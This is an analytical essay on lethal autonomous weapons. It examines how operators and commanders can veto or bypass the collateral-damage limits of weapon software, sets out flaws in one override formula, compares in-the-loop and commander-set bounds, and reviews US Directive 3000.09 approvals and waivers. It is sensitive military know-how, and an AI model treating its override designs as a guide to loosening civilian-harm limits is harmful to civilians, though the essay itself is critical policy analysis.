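The responsibility advisor lets an operator reverse the governor's decision. The final permission comes from an exclusive-or operation, written XOR, which returns "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's setting XOR operator's override

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Do not fire | The block stands |
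| Do not fire | On | Can fire | The operator bypasses the block |
| Can fire | Off | Can fire | The weapon may attack as its rules require |
| Can fire | On | Do not fire | The operator vetoes the attack |

The same switch serves as a bypass and a veto, but the procedures differ. One person can issue a veto from the operator's console, and it takes effect immediately. Arkin compared it to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

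Before permitting a blocked attack, the operator must review and separately acknowledge each prohibition it would violate. The advisor displays each one with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion, and can show the underlying law on request. The attack then needs two-key authorization, in which the weapon must receive two validated messages, in the correct order, from two authorized parties acting independently. Neither message may originate on the platform that launched the weapon. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the two parties be the operator and the operator's immediate superior.

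Even then, the advisor keeps checking the constraints. If violations remain when the operator is about to fire, the system displays a warning and the operator has to confirm the shot, which the paper calls a "two-trigger" pull. The warning can also include a notice that no mission rule requires the attack. The system logs the override and sends a message to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Notifying international authorities is the bolder proposal, because an army would be reporting its own possibly unlawful attack during the operation. In the magazine interview, Arkin mentioned only military lawyers and said he hoped the message would discourage illegal engagements.

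Arkin and his coauthors base their case for a bypass on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders might have to override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". They would leave that decision to people, who would bear responsibility for it. Yet they generally advise against the bypass and add that it "may be wise to omit it entirely". Without it, the system could err only by failing to fire.

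That advice is persuasive for constraints that encode the law, because no officer can waive the law, but less so for limits set by policy. The constraint record has an "origin" field that distinguishes the two, so a designer could allow a bypass when the field lists the rules of engagement and refuse it when the field lists the laws of war. In the prototype, the field only informs people, and the governor does not use it to make decisions.

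Requiring two keys protects against one person's haste or malice, but it doesn't ensure that either key holder is senior. An operator and an immediate superior could be a sergeant and a lieutenant, whereas the old American procedure could refer a strike above the limit to Washington for approval. To reproduce the manual's chain of approval, the software would also need to store the highest collateral-damage estimate each officer may accept.

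The warning screen may also fail to explain why an attack was blocked over collateral damage. It lists violated prohibitions, but the governor can also block an attack because the search found no acceptable weapon and release point, in which case there may be no prohibition to list. To understand what they were approving, the two approvers would need to see the forecast itself, including the number of people at risk, the age of the information and the alternatives the program rejected.

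Arkin and his coauthors implemented only part of the advisor, and their feasibility test covered the briefing before a mission. An experimenter played an inexperienced user who logged in and tried to start two missions. The advisor checked the user's identity and training date, displayed the mission's obligations one by one, and then showed any prohibitions that had changed since the training. The user then typed a name to accept responsibility. The advisor displayed the right rules for both the cemetery mission and one based on video of an Apache helicopter crew attacking a wounded man. The test showed that the briefing software worked, but it had one staged user and no override to approve, so it cannot show whether an officer in combat would read the warnings.

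### When a veto becomes permission

The four cases in the permission table describe a single moment, but the governor repeats its checks whenever the control software proposes an attack. The example below shows a possible fault in the XOR formula when the checks are repeated. It is an inference from the formula, and Arkin and his coauthors did not observe this failure.

Suppose the governor permits an attack on the truck. The operator sees a child at the window and vetoes it, so the final permission becomes "do not fire". A minute later, an ambulance stops beside the truck. The governor detects it and changes its setting to "do not fire", while the operator's override is still on. The formula now returns "can fire", even though the operator has vetoed the attack and the governor has blocked it.

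Two-key authorization prevents this if the program requires both keys whenever the final permission contradicts the governor's block. It does not help if the program checks for keys only when someone presses the override, because a veto needs only one person's authority. The weapon might not fire at once, since the control software would still have to order the shot, but the operator would think she had already stopped it.

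The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two officers override a block on attacking a launcher, and the governor then receives better data and permits the attack without the override. The formula changes the result to "do not fire" even though both the officers and the software now allow the attack. This error is the safer of the two, but the launcher could still fire rockets at the town.

Treating the override as a single reversal, with no lasting effect, would avoid both errors but create another. The governor would overwrite the operator's veto at its next check. A better solution is to keep the veto and the two-key release as separate signals:

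final permission = (governor permits OR two-key release) AND NOT veto

Changing the governor's setting can now no longer turn a veto into permission. The release still needs an end point, so that approval to hit the truck beside one house does not also cover hitting it after it parks beside a school.

In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a related problem, in which a weapon loses permission to attack because enemy jamming has degraded its sensors. A brief clear signal could restore full permission, and the next disturbance would remove it again. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping" and warns that an enemy could provoke it deliberately. His rule is to withdraw permission immediately but restore it slowly, after the evidence has remained good for some time, other sources have confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh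 input.

Oktenli also wants each restored permission to depend on the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the software version or the navigation data changes before the shot, the old authorization should not carry over. He is writing about permissions that software regains, but the principle also suits a commander's bypass. The colonel based his approval on a particular image of the truck and its surroundings, so if a bus full of passengers then pulled up beside the truck, that would be a good reason to ask him again.

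### A protocol without a permitting override

*Humanitarian Algorithms*, a self-published proposal by Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, handles conflicting instructions differently. The weapon turns sensor data into a "codified key", a record that includes the target's identity, status and behavior and the time of observation. The key triggers one of fourteen switching rules. If it triggers more than one, the command module registers a "key clash", cancels any action that has not yet begun and waits for a new key. Conflicting rules would stop the attack in the ambulance example. Neither the "by-pass" rule nor the "override" rule can release a blocked shot.

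The protocol is less cautious in other parts, such as the "Gotcha" rule, which lets a weapon attack a target that it has learned to regard as hostile by observing it. Musandu also criticizes Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that could become a "choke" and prevent legitimate attacks, because the governor does not learn and its programmers cannot foresee every situation. An override that permits blocked attacks is one way to address that problem, but Musandu's protocol does not include one. He published no computer code and reported no tests.

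### The software of 2026

Arkin's designs did not lead directly to a known weapon. His Army grant was worth $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, and he told the magazine that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback". In an essay published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), he wrote that ethical software for autonomous systems was at a very early stage and that he thought its use in battle was probably a decade or two away. He also reported that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School had tested related constraints that keep unmanned undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas. A no-go area is much easier to encode than proportionality, because the vehicle only has to determine its own position.

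DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has since funded Arkin to work on measuring whether autonomous weapons comply with the law. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Arkin, Wagner and colleagues wrote with engineers from Lockheed Martin, proposes "readiness levels" for such weapons. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that standard. Optional letters mark qualities beyond the legal minimum, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm.

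To produce the scores, testers would simulate many variations of a mission and combine the weapon's behavior with ratings of the mission's ethical difficulty and the weapon's capabilities. The paper reuses its example of the convoy, hospital, apartment building and taxi. It does not specify who may change a collateral-damage limit. If someone did change it, testers would have to repeat the simulations with the bypass active, because a score earned with a limit of one does not show how the weapon behaves with a limit of five.

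Another current technique, runtime assurance, resembles the governor more closely. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum explains it in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article on American combat software. A monitor checks the autonomy software as it runs and keeps it within bounds that engineers have already validated. If the software is about to leave those bounds, the monitor can switch to a fallback mode or return control to a human operator.

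Engineers could presumably make a casualty limit one of the bounds. Mako presents runtime assurance as a way to make a weapon predictable and controllable, but he does not describe a monitor that enforces such a limit or explain what the human operator may authorize after taking control. If the operator can order the blocked attack, the handover lets one person bypass the limit, whereas it works more like a veto if the operator can only end the mission or choose another target.

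The US Air Force is standardizing the software around such controls. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a common set of interfaces for autonomous aircraft. According to slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, the company that builds an aircraft supplies its basic flight software, and another company can supply the software for tactics and missions. The first major use is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones.

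The Air Force validated the architecture in February 2026. That month, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software flew a General Atomics aircraft for four hours. Mako writes that a ground operator gave high-level commands and could intervene at any time. In April, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between mission programs from three companies during a three-hour flight. The U.S. Air Force's official overview, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, lists another flight in which Talon IQ practiced combat patrol and target engagement maneuvers under Shield AI software. The tests show that different mission programs can control the same aircraft. None of the accounts describes a test of a collateral-damage limit or a command-level bypass.

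The Air Force announced the standard's public release on July 28, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates without affecting airworthiness. A collateral-damage limit would probably belong in the mission software, which the Air Force wants to be able to change quickly. According to the official overview, new behaviors can also reach the entire uncrewed fleet at once. A single update could then protect civilians wherever the fleet operates by correcting a faulty estimate, or endanger them by raising a limit from one to five.

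If an aircraft changes programs in flight, the replacement software must receive any limit a commander has lowered, such as the limit for one village, and any veto still in force before it takes control. The overview describes the interfaces that make a swap possible but names no authority over engagement limits, so the engineers' implementation would determine whether an aircraft keeps its restrictions during the swap.

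A companion standard, the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), covers the messages that military machines exchange. Its overview mentions command messages, situation reports and compliance requirements, but does not identify the officers who may change a limit. The Air Force has also published the message definitions, which might include a command that alters a constraint. Finding one would show only that the standard allows such a command. An operation's orders or the aircraft's access controls would still have to establish who may send it.

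A US Navy planning project comes closest to letting operators set the limits. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *US Navy PMA-281 selects GA-ASI for CAMP project*, General Atomics will demonstrate planning software that could include settings for rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds". The project aims to do this on an MQ-20 Avenger drone during a 2026 fleet exercise. Such settings could let planners enter a certainty threshold of 0.95 or a casualty limit of one. The magazine does not report who may change the settings, whether a change needs a second person, or whether anyone can change them after takeoff.

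## How a command-level bypass differs from a human in the loop

An army could truthfully say that a human is in control both when an operator approves a single shot and when a commander raises a casualty limit. But the operator and the commander know very different things when they decide, and their decisions stay in effect for different lengths of time.

### Six points of comparison

The bypass in this table raises the collateral-damage limit of an autonomous weapon for a set period.

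| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Command-level bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether one engagement goes ahead | Whether to stop an engagement | Which rule the software applies |
| When | After someone or something has found the target, and before the shot | While the weapon is attacking | Possibly before anyone has found a target |
| Who decides | An operator, or the officer directing the strike | A supervising operator | A commander with authority over the limit |
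| On what information | The image, identification and damage estimate for that target | The same, if the display shows them in time | A general picture of the operation |
| How many engagements, and for how long | One | Any that the supervisor can follow while the weapon is active | All that fit the new rule until it expires |
| What happens if nobody acts | The weapon does not fire | The weapon fires | The old limit stays in force, but once someone has raised it, the weapon fires |

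Suppose the radio link fails. A human-in-the-loop weapon holds its fire because no approval can reach it. An autonomous weapon with a collateral-damage limit of five also holds its fire against a target with an estimate of eight. But if a colonel has already raised the limit to ten, the autonomous weapon attacks that target, and nobody can stop it while the link is down.

A bypass for a single shot works more like a human in the loop, because the officers look at one target and the weapon stays blocked unless they release it. But unlike an operator approving an ordinary strike, they also set aside a rule.

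"Human in the loop" covers very different amounts of thought. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describe four ways for a person to take part in choosing a target:

1. The person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
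2. The machine offers a list and the person chooses from it.
3. The machine selects a target and the person must approve the attack.
4. The machine selects and attacks unless the person cancels.

The fourth is a human on the loop. Boulanin and colleagues warn that the second and third can amount to autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems" if the person rubber-stamps what the machine proposes.

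A human in the loop can contribute little to the decision to fire. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can fire automatically or leave the decision to an operator. Ford points out in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that even when the operator decides, the system selects the targets and supplies all the data. He asks whether the operator adds anything or is "just pressing a button". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US delegation's statement to a UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

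A commander who spends an hour with a lawyer before raising a collateral-damage limit may think harder than an operator who clicks "approve" twenty times. But the commander is deciding on a rule rather than a particular target.

### Twenty targets

Suppose a weapon's limit is five expected civilian deaths per strike. Its software finds 20 enemy vehicles over two hours, each parked beside an occupied building. It estimates eight civilian deaths for each strike, so the limit blocks all 20.

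With a human in the loop, an officer authorized to accept up to ten deaths per strike reviews the 20 targets one by one. She sees an estimate for each and has an average of six minutes to decide. At eight expected deaths per strike, approving every strike gives an expected total of 160 deaths, and refusing the five least important reduces it to 120. After the tenth approval, she can see that she has already accepted 80 expected deaths, and she may decide that the remaining vehicles are not worth another 80.

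With a bypass, a commander raises the limit to ten for two hours. All 20 strikes are now permissible, with the same 160 expected deaths, after one decision that may precede every estimate. The number in the order is ten, and 160 appears nowhere in it. The most the commander can calculate beforehand is a ceiling:

highest total the order permits = limit per strike × number of strikes

For 20 strikes, that is 200 deaths. If nobody knows how many targets the weapon will find, only the number of bombs it carries limits the total.

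A human in the loop does not guarantee a lower toll, since the officer may approve everything. But she has 20 chances to refuse, each time considering a particular building. Experiments can measure how often people use such chances.

The same limit also applies to targets of different military value. Three of the vehicles might be rocket launchers about to fire on a town, and the other 17 might be empty trucks. An officer looking at each could accept eight deaths to stop a launcher but not to destroy a truck. A limit of ten permits both strikes, so the software would need a separate proportionality test to distinguish them.

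### Safeguards that narrow the gap

A designer can bring a bypass closer to individual approval by restricting what it covers. Suppose the weapon in the example finds one vehicle every six minutes, eight of the 20 vehicles are in one sector north of a river, and three are launchers. Each safeguard below applies separately to the limit of ten.

| Safeguard | Setting | Strikes permitted | Expected deaths | Remaining weakness |
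|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | 30 minutes | 5 | 40 | Covers any vehicle found early, however unimportant |
| Area | The northern sector | 8 | 64 | Civilians may move into the sector |
| Cap on the total | 40 expected deaths | 5 | 40 | The first targets found use up the allowance |
| Target class | Rocket launchers | 3 | 24 | The software may mistake a truck for a launcher |
| Fresh approval for each use | One officer per strike | 0 to 20 | 0 to 160 | The officer may approve by reflex |

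The weapon itself has to store the bypass's expiry time, because if the old limit returns only when headquarters sends a message, an enemy who jams the radio can keep the higher limit in force. The commander can judge a bypass more concretely when it is limited by area and target class, because planners can study one sector or find out what launchers are doing there.

A cap on total deaths is the only one of these safeguards that puts the cumulative number of deaths into the order. It requires a count shared by all the drones. If four drones cannot communicate and each has its own cap of 40, together they may cause the full 160 expected deaths. The count would also consist of estimates, so if each strike killed 12 people instead of the expected eight, the attacks would stop after 60 deaths, with the count at 40.

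Requiring fresh approval for each use of the bypass puts a human in the loop for some of the weapon's attacks. The weapon could attack by itself when the estimate is five or below, need an officer's approval when it is between six and ten, and be barred from attacking when it is higher. If the link to the officer failed, only the attacks that need approval would stop. This design comes closest to the American strike manual, in which exceeding a number changed who had to approve a strike. It is also somewhat slower, and speed is often the reason for using an autonomous weapon.

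The safeguards work best together. An order limited to launchers in the northern sector for half an hour might permit only one strike, and the commander could then look at that target.

### Whether an override makes the robot an extension of the soldier

Arkin and colleagues claim that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier. On this view, a robot acts as an autonomous agent when it follows its own constraints, but when it fires because a person has overruled them, it carries out that person's choice, as a rifle does.

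This fits a bypass for one shot under the two-key procedure. The two people know the target and roughly when the bomb will fall, and they have chosen to hit it, so the software does little more than aim.

The comparison with a rifle fits a changed limit much less well. After the colonel raises the limit from five to ten for two hours, the drone still chooses which vehicle to attack and when, so the colonel cannot name the target beforehand. The drone is no more like a rifle than before, and it can now attack by itself in places where it previously had to hold its fire. A commander who gives troops looser rules of engagement is a better comparison, except that a soldier may notice children in a doorway and hold fire even though the new rules permit the shot.

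The claim also depends on how long an override lasts, because the robot is an extension of the soldier only for the target and circumstances the soldier had in mind.

### The case for control by prior bounds

Some writers think a commander exercises enough control by setting good bounds before the weapon is activated. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it. He wants the Pentagon to define what commanders must do before activation instead of concentrating on what an operator can do afterward.

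His framework has four parts: trained and certified users, a commander with authority to release the weapon, restrictions for the mission, and investigation when something goes wrong. Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and would refine the permitted targets for each phase of the operation. Release authority would depend on the weapon and the theater, as it does for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.

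In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt makes a related proposal, the advance control directive, because some machines act too fast for a person to follow and others so slowly that a person's attention drifts. The directive would let commanders do their thinking outside the time pressure of the operation. A team of commanders, lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists would rehearse the mission, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones. The directive would then record, among other things, the expected terrain and weather, the legal obligations, the safety procedures and the records the machine must keep for later review. Devitt argues that a weapon should have such a directive if it is justified, without arguing that any particular weapon is.

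She takes the model from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. She admits that although the directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, much of the evidence shows no link to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that few conversations anticipate. She responds that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people have planned for, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

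The analogy is also weak because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander who signs a control directive accepts risks mainly to other people. Devitt replies that commanders still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the medical directive rests on the consent of the person at risk, and the family in the house beside the truck hasn't consented.

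Supporters of bounds set in advance make a strong argument that requiring a human decision on every attack may produce only a tired operator pressing a button. Boulanin and colleagues report that people perform worse as passive supervisors than when they are actively involved. They also cite a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and an additional safety officer, so ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Careful preparation may be a better use of human judgment than having that many people watch screens, especially where an enemy can jam the links.

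### The case for judgment on each attack

The opposing view is usually called meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, bases it on two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's advice, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. "Meaningful" marks a threshold that governments still have to define. According to Deveraux, Russia objected in 2024 that such terms have no general relation to law and only politicize the discussion.

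Roff and Moyes list what control requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place of use.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

A two-hour bypass could satisfy the first and last of these. The other two are harder to satisfy because the commander has no information about buildings the weapon has not yet found, and any information available at the start becomes more outdated with each strike.

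Roff and Moyes also read the law's duty of precaution, which applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", as requiring a separate judgment for each attack. They therefore hold that control takes more than an order from a strategic or operational headquarters, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. On this view, the commander who raised the limit for 20 separate strikes has not controlled any of them.

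Their argument depends on the meaning of "attack", which they concede the law leaves open. One attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, but nobody has settled how close together these must be or how long the attack may last. If 20 vehicles in one valley on one afternoon are a single attack, as a defender of the bypass could say, the commander must weigh all 160 expected deaths against the military value of all 20 vehicles. If they are 20 attacks, the commander must weigh each one separately. Ordering only "no more than ten per strike" meets neither requirement.

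Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile. By the same reasoning, raising the collateral-damage limit during a flight is a new decision to endanger people, since it exposes households that the old limit protected. The commander should therefore reassess the attack at that point instead of relying on the assessment made before launch.

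Some soldiers reach a similar view from experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same direction, so he gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

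Ramos concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill in close ground combat but never make it. A child crouching by a road, he writes, could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier reads the scene while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. His own story is weak evidence that human judgment is reliable, because an experienced leader used several sources to assess one engagement and still got it wrong. He accepts that software that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story better supports his position on responsibility, because everyone knew immediately who had decided and why.

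The best objection to control by prior bounds is that circumstances can change after planning ends. Families may return to their houses, fighters may surrender, and a military building may go back to civilian use. A person looking at the target can respond to such changes, and can also show mercy where the law would permit the shot. A commander who settled everything in advance can do so only by recalling the weapon in time. Deveraux's claim that a human is always in the loop does not answer this objection. If designing and launching a weapon count as being in the loop, the phrase applies equally to the officer who studied 20 buildings and the commander who saw none, so an army cannot use it to decide which of them it needs.

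### Why a bypass is the hard case

The two sides disagree less about easy environments than their slogans suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Boulanin and colleagues think constant supervision might be unnecessary in a few static and predictable settings, particularly against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. One judgment can cover many attacks in these settings because the attacks are so similar.

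A bypass of a collateral-damage limit has no use where no civilians are present, because the estimate there is zero and a limit of five never blocks an attack. Commanders need to raise the limit only when they expect civilians to die, usually in villages, in towns and on roads, where targets differ most from one another. The best examples for control by prior bounds come from places without civilians, so they lend little support to a bypass that covers a period of time.

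Deveraux borrows a justification from Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, that has the same problem. Work holds that a person has exercised appropriate judgment if the use of the weapon follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Releasing a bomb at a known launcher meets that standard. Raising a limit for two hours is a decision about which attacks to allow, and it meets the standard only if the commander also has particular attacks in mind.

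A bypass approved in the middle of a battle also lacks the preparation that gives Devitt's directive its authority. The directive is prepared slowly and with full information, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts cannot properly take responsibility for what follows. The directive could state in advance who may raise the limit, how far, against which targets and for how long, so that the team could rehearse the bypass along with the rest of the mission. If a request went beyond those terms, an officer would have to look at the actual target before the weapon could fire.

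## What policy says about approving autonomous weapons and waiving the review

In the American forces, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before a commander can raise a limit in it. They do this under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. They approve a type of weapon for an intended use, and a unit that receives the weapon still needs permission to strike.

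The directive covers armed systems from design to combat use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and unarmed platforms. An unarmed scout drone therefore seems to be excluded, even if the crew of an armed aircraft relies on the drone's labels for every strike.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The department's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise that judgment before takeoff by choosing the valley, the class of target and the time, which is close to Deveraux's view of control.

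The rule concerns what the design allows, so a weapon could satisfy it even if an officer raised its casualty limit without reading the request. Other paragraphs cover the officer's conduct, stating that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, credits the department with recognizing the value of human judgment but objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. The crew of a gun that shoots down missiles has seconds to act, while the supervisor of a drone that hunts trucks may have an hour, so the vagueness is useful because no single level would suit both. But two reviewers could disagree about whether a commander exercises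 enough judgment under a two-hour bypass, and the text would not settle the matter.

### Which weapons need senior review

Certain autonomous weapons need high-level approval, called senior review, before development and again before fielding. The department exempts four groups of weapons, three of them only when used against materiel (equipment rather than people). The table shows how these rules apply to seven hypothetical weapons.

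| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks each truck | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| The same drone with a mode for picking trucks by itself when the radio link fails | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers | Yes | Supervision alone does not exempt an attacking weapon |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Local defense against materiel |
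| The same gun with a mode for selecting people on shore | Yes | The exemption covers only materiel |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | Defense of an uncrewed vessel against materiel |
| Device that stalls truck engines with radio waves | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |

None of the exemptions depends on whether civilians are nearby. A supervised gun that defends a base in a city needs no senior review, even though debris from the missiles it hits could fall on houses. The gun still needs the department's ordinary approvals and a legal review.

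Program officials are supposed to document an exemption before development and again before fielding. The large regional and functional headquarters must then use the weapon only as the exemption allows. If a ship's captain wanted to use the missile-defense gun against people on shore, the headquarters would first need senior approval.

### Who signs, and what they check

Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. If the three do not approve, the program stops.

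Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The department's definition covers prototypes but not tests, exercises or experiments. A drone could therefore drop live bombs on a test range for months before its fielding review, but it would need the review before flying any combat mission.

Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment;
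- the weapon will complete its engagements within a set time and area, or else stop or ask an operator;
- its target selection and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", consistent with what commanders and operators intend;
- the design minimizes the likelihood and consequences of failures;
- there are plans for realistic testing, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the officials approve fielding, testers must already have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and lawyers must have finished their review. The officials also check that monitoring is in place that can detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that might cause failures.

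The clause on non-targets comes closest to a collateral-damage limit, but it sets no number and ties the acceptable risk to what commanders intend. The officials could approve a weapon with a limit of one, ten or no numerical limit. They must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The same speed would make it easy to loosen a limit, as with the Air Force's fleet-wide updates.

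### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive the senior review. Only the deputy secretary can grant the waiver.

A waiver removes the need for the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The rule on human judgment, the separate testing requirements, the service's legal review and the duty to obey the law of war still apply. But the three officials would no longer verify that the weapon meets those standards, and the service that wants the weapon would have to judge more of its own work.

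The department does not define urgent military need, and the waiver paragraph does not set an expiry date or require a later review or public disclosure. Suppose enemy rocket crews are killing soldiers every day and the army has a drone that can hunt the launchers by itself. More people could die while the army waits for two rounds of approval, so the case for a waiver is strong. A year later the emergency may be over, yet the drone could still be in service without anyone having reviewed it. An expiry date would solve this problem while keeping the waiver.

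A waiver lets an army field the drone without senior review. It is not a command-level bypass, because it leaves the casualty limit in the drone's software unchanged.

Outsiders cannot tell how often officials have used either the review or the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. This could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that any that did had received a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2023). When asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had since gone through the review, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

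The group argues that transparency is necessary to build trust. The Department of Defense says in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* that it is committed to being a "transparent global leader" on responsible policies for military autonomy. The claim is fair for the directive, which anyone can read, but not for the decisions officials make under it.

### Changing a limit in a fielded weapon

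The Department of Defense directive does not specify who may change a collateral-damage limit in a fielded weapon. It uses the term "collateral damage" only in its glossary, in the definition of an unintended engagement. Since commanders must follow the rules of engagement, the authority to change a limit presumably comes from the orders for each operation, as it did for human planners under the cut-off value.

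Whether a change requires a new senior review depends on how far the weapon departs from what the officials approved. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the approval. Limits on civilian harm are not on this list, so the answer probably depends on the kind of change:

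- **A change within the approved settings.** The officials approved a weapon with limits from zero to five, and a colonel raises the limit from one to five. The algorithm and the approved use stay the same, so no new review seems necessary.
- **A change beyond them.** The colonel enters ten. If the approval specified a maximum of five, the weapon is now outside its scope. If the approval specified no maximum, the case for a new review is much weaker.
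- **A software update.** Engineers delete the limit or add a bypass. The algorithm has changed, and someone has to decide whether the difference is substantial.
- **A new setting for the weapon.** A headquarters raises the limit so that a drone approved for desert convoys can attack in a town. The new environment would probably require a review even if the limit had stayed the same.

The services must submit any weapon that needs senior approval, and a Pentagon working group can advise them on whether a weapon needs it. A regional commander who wants a higher limit during a battle is not on the list of people who may ask the group for advice.

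The department's testing rules may cover changes that do not trigger a new review. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes to it must also be tested. The Pentagon's testing director can also order tests of each new or revised "operating state", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. A casualty limit of ten instead of five could fit that definition. Because a test program cannot be run during a battle, developers would have to test the weapon with the raised limit before fielding it.

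Two other passages could support a bypass. One requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate "system functions". If the check against the casualty limit is such a function, this could justify a switch that turns it off, although the drafters may have meant only a way to stop the weapon. Under the other passage, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Arkin and his coauthors favored lower risk when they suggested omitting the bypass.

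### What the January 2026 memo changed

In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), writes that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The memo's text does not support that reading, because it mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09 (Department of War, 2026). Five months later, AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the 2023 directive, including its wording on human judgment, as current. Outsiders cannot check the memo's classified annex, but nothing public shows a repeal.

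The group's broader worry about safeguards has better support. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can "waive non-statutory requirements".

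The senior review appears to be such a requirement, because it comes from a Pentagon directive. The Department of War lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". On a broad reading, the board could waive the senior review without a finding of urgent military need. On a narrow reading, the deputy secretary must still decide under the directive's specific procedure. The memo does not make clear which reading is right. The difference matters because the board is meant to speed up fielding, whereas the deputy secretary is not one of the reviewers and decides on waivers under the directive.

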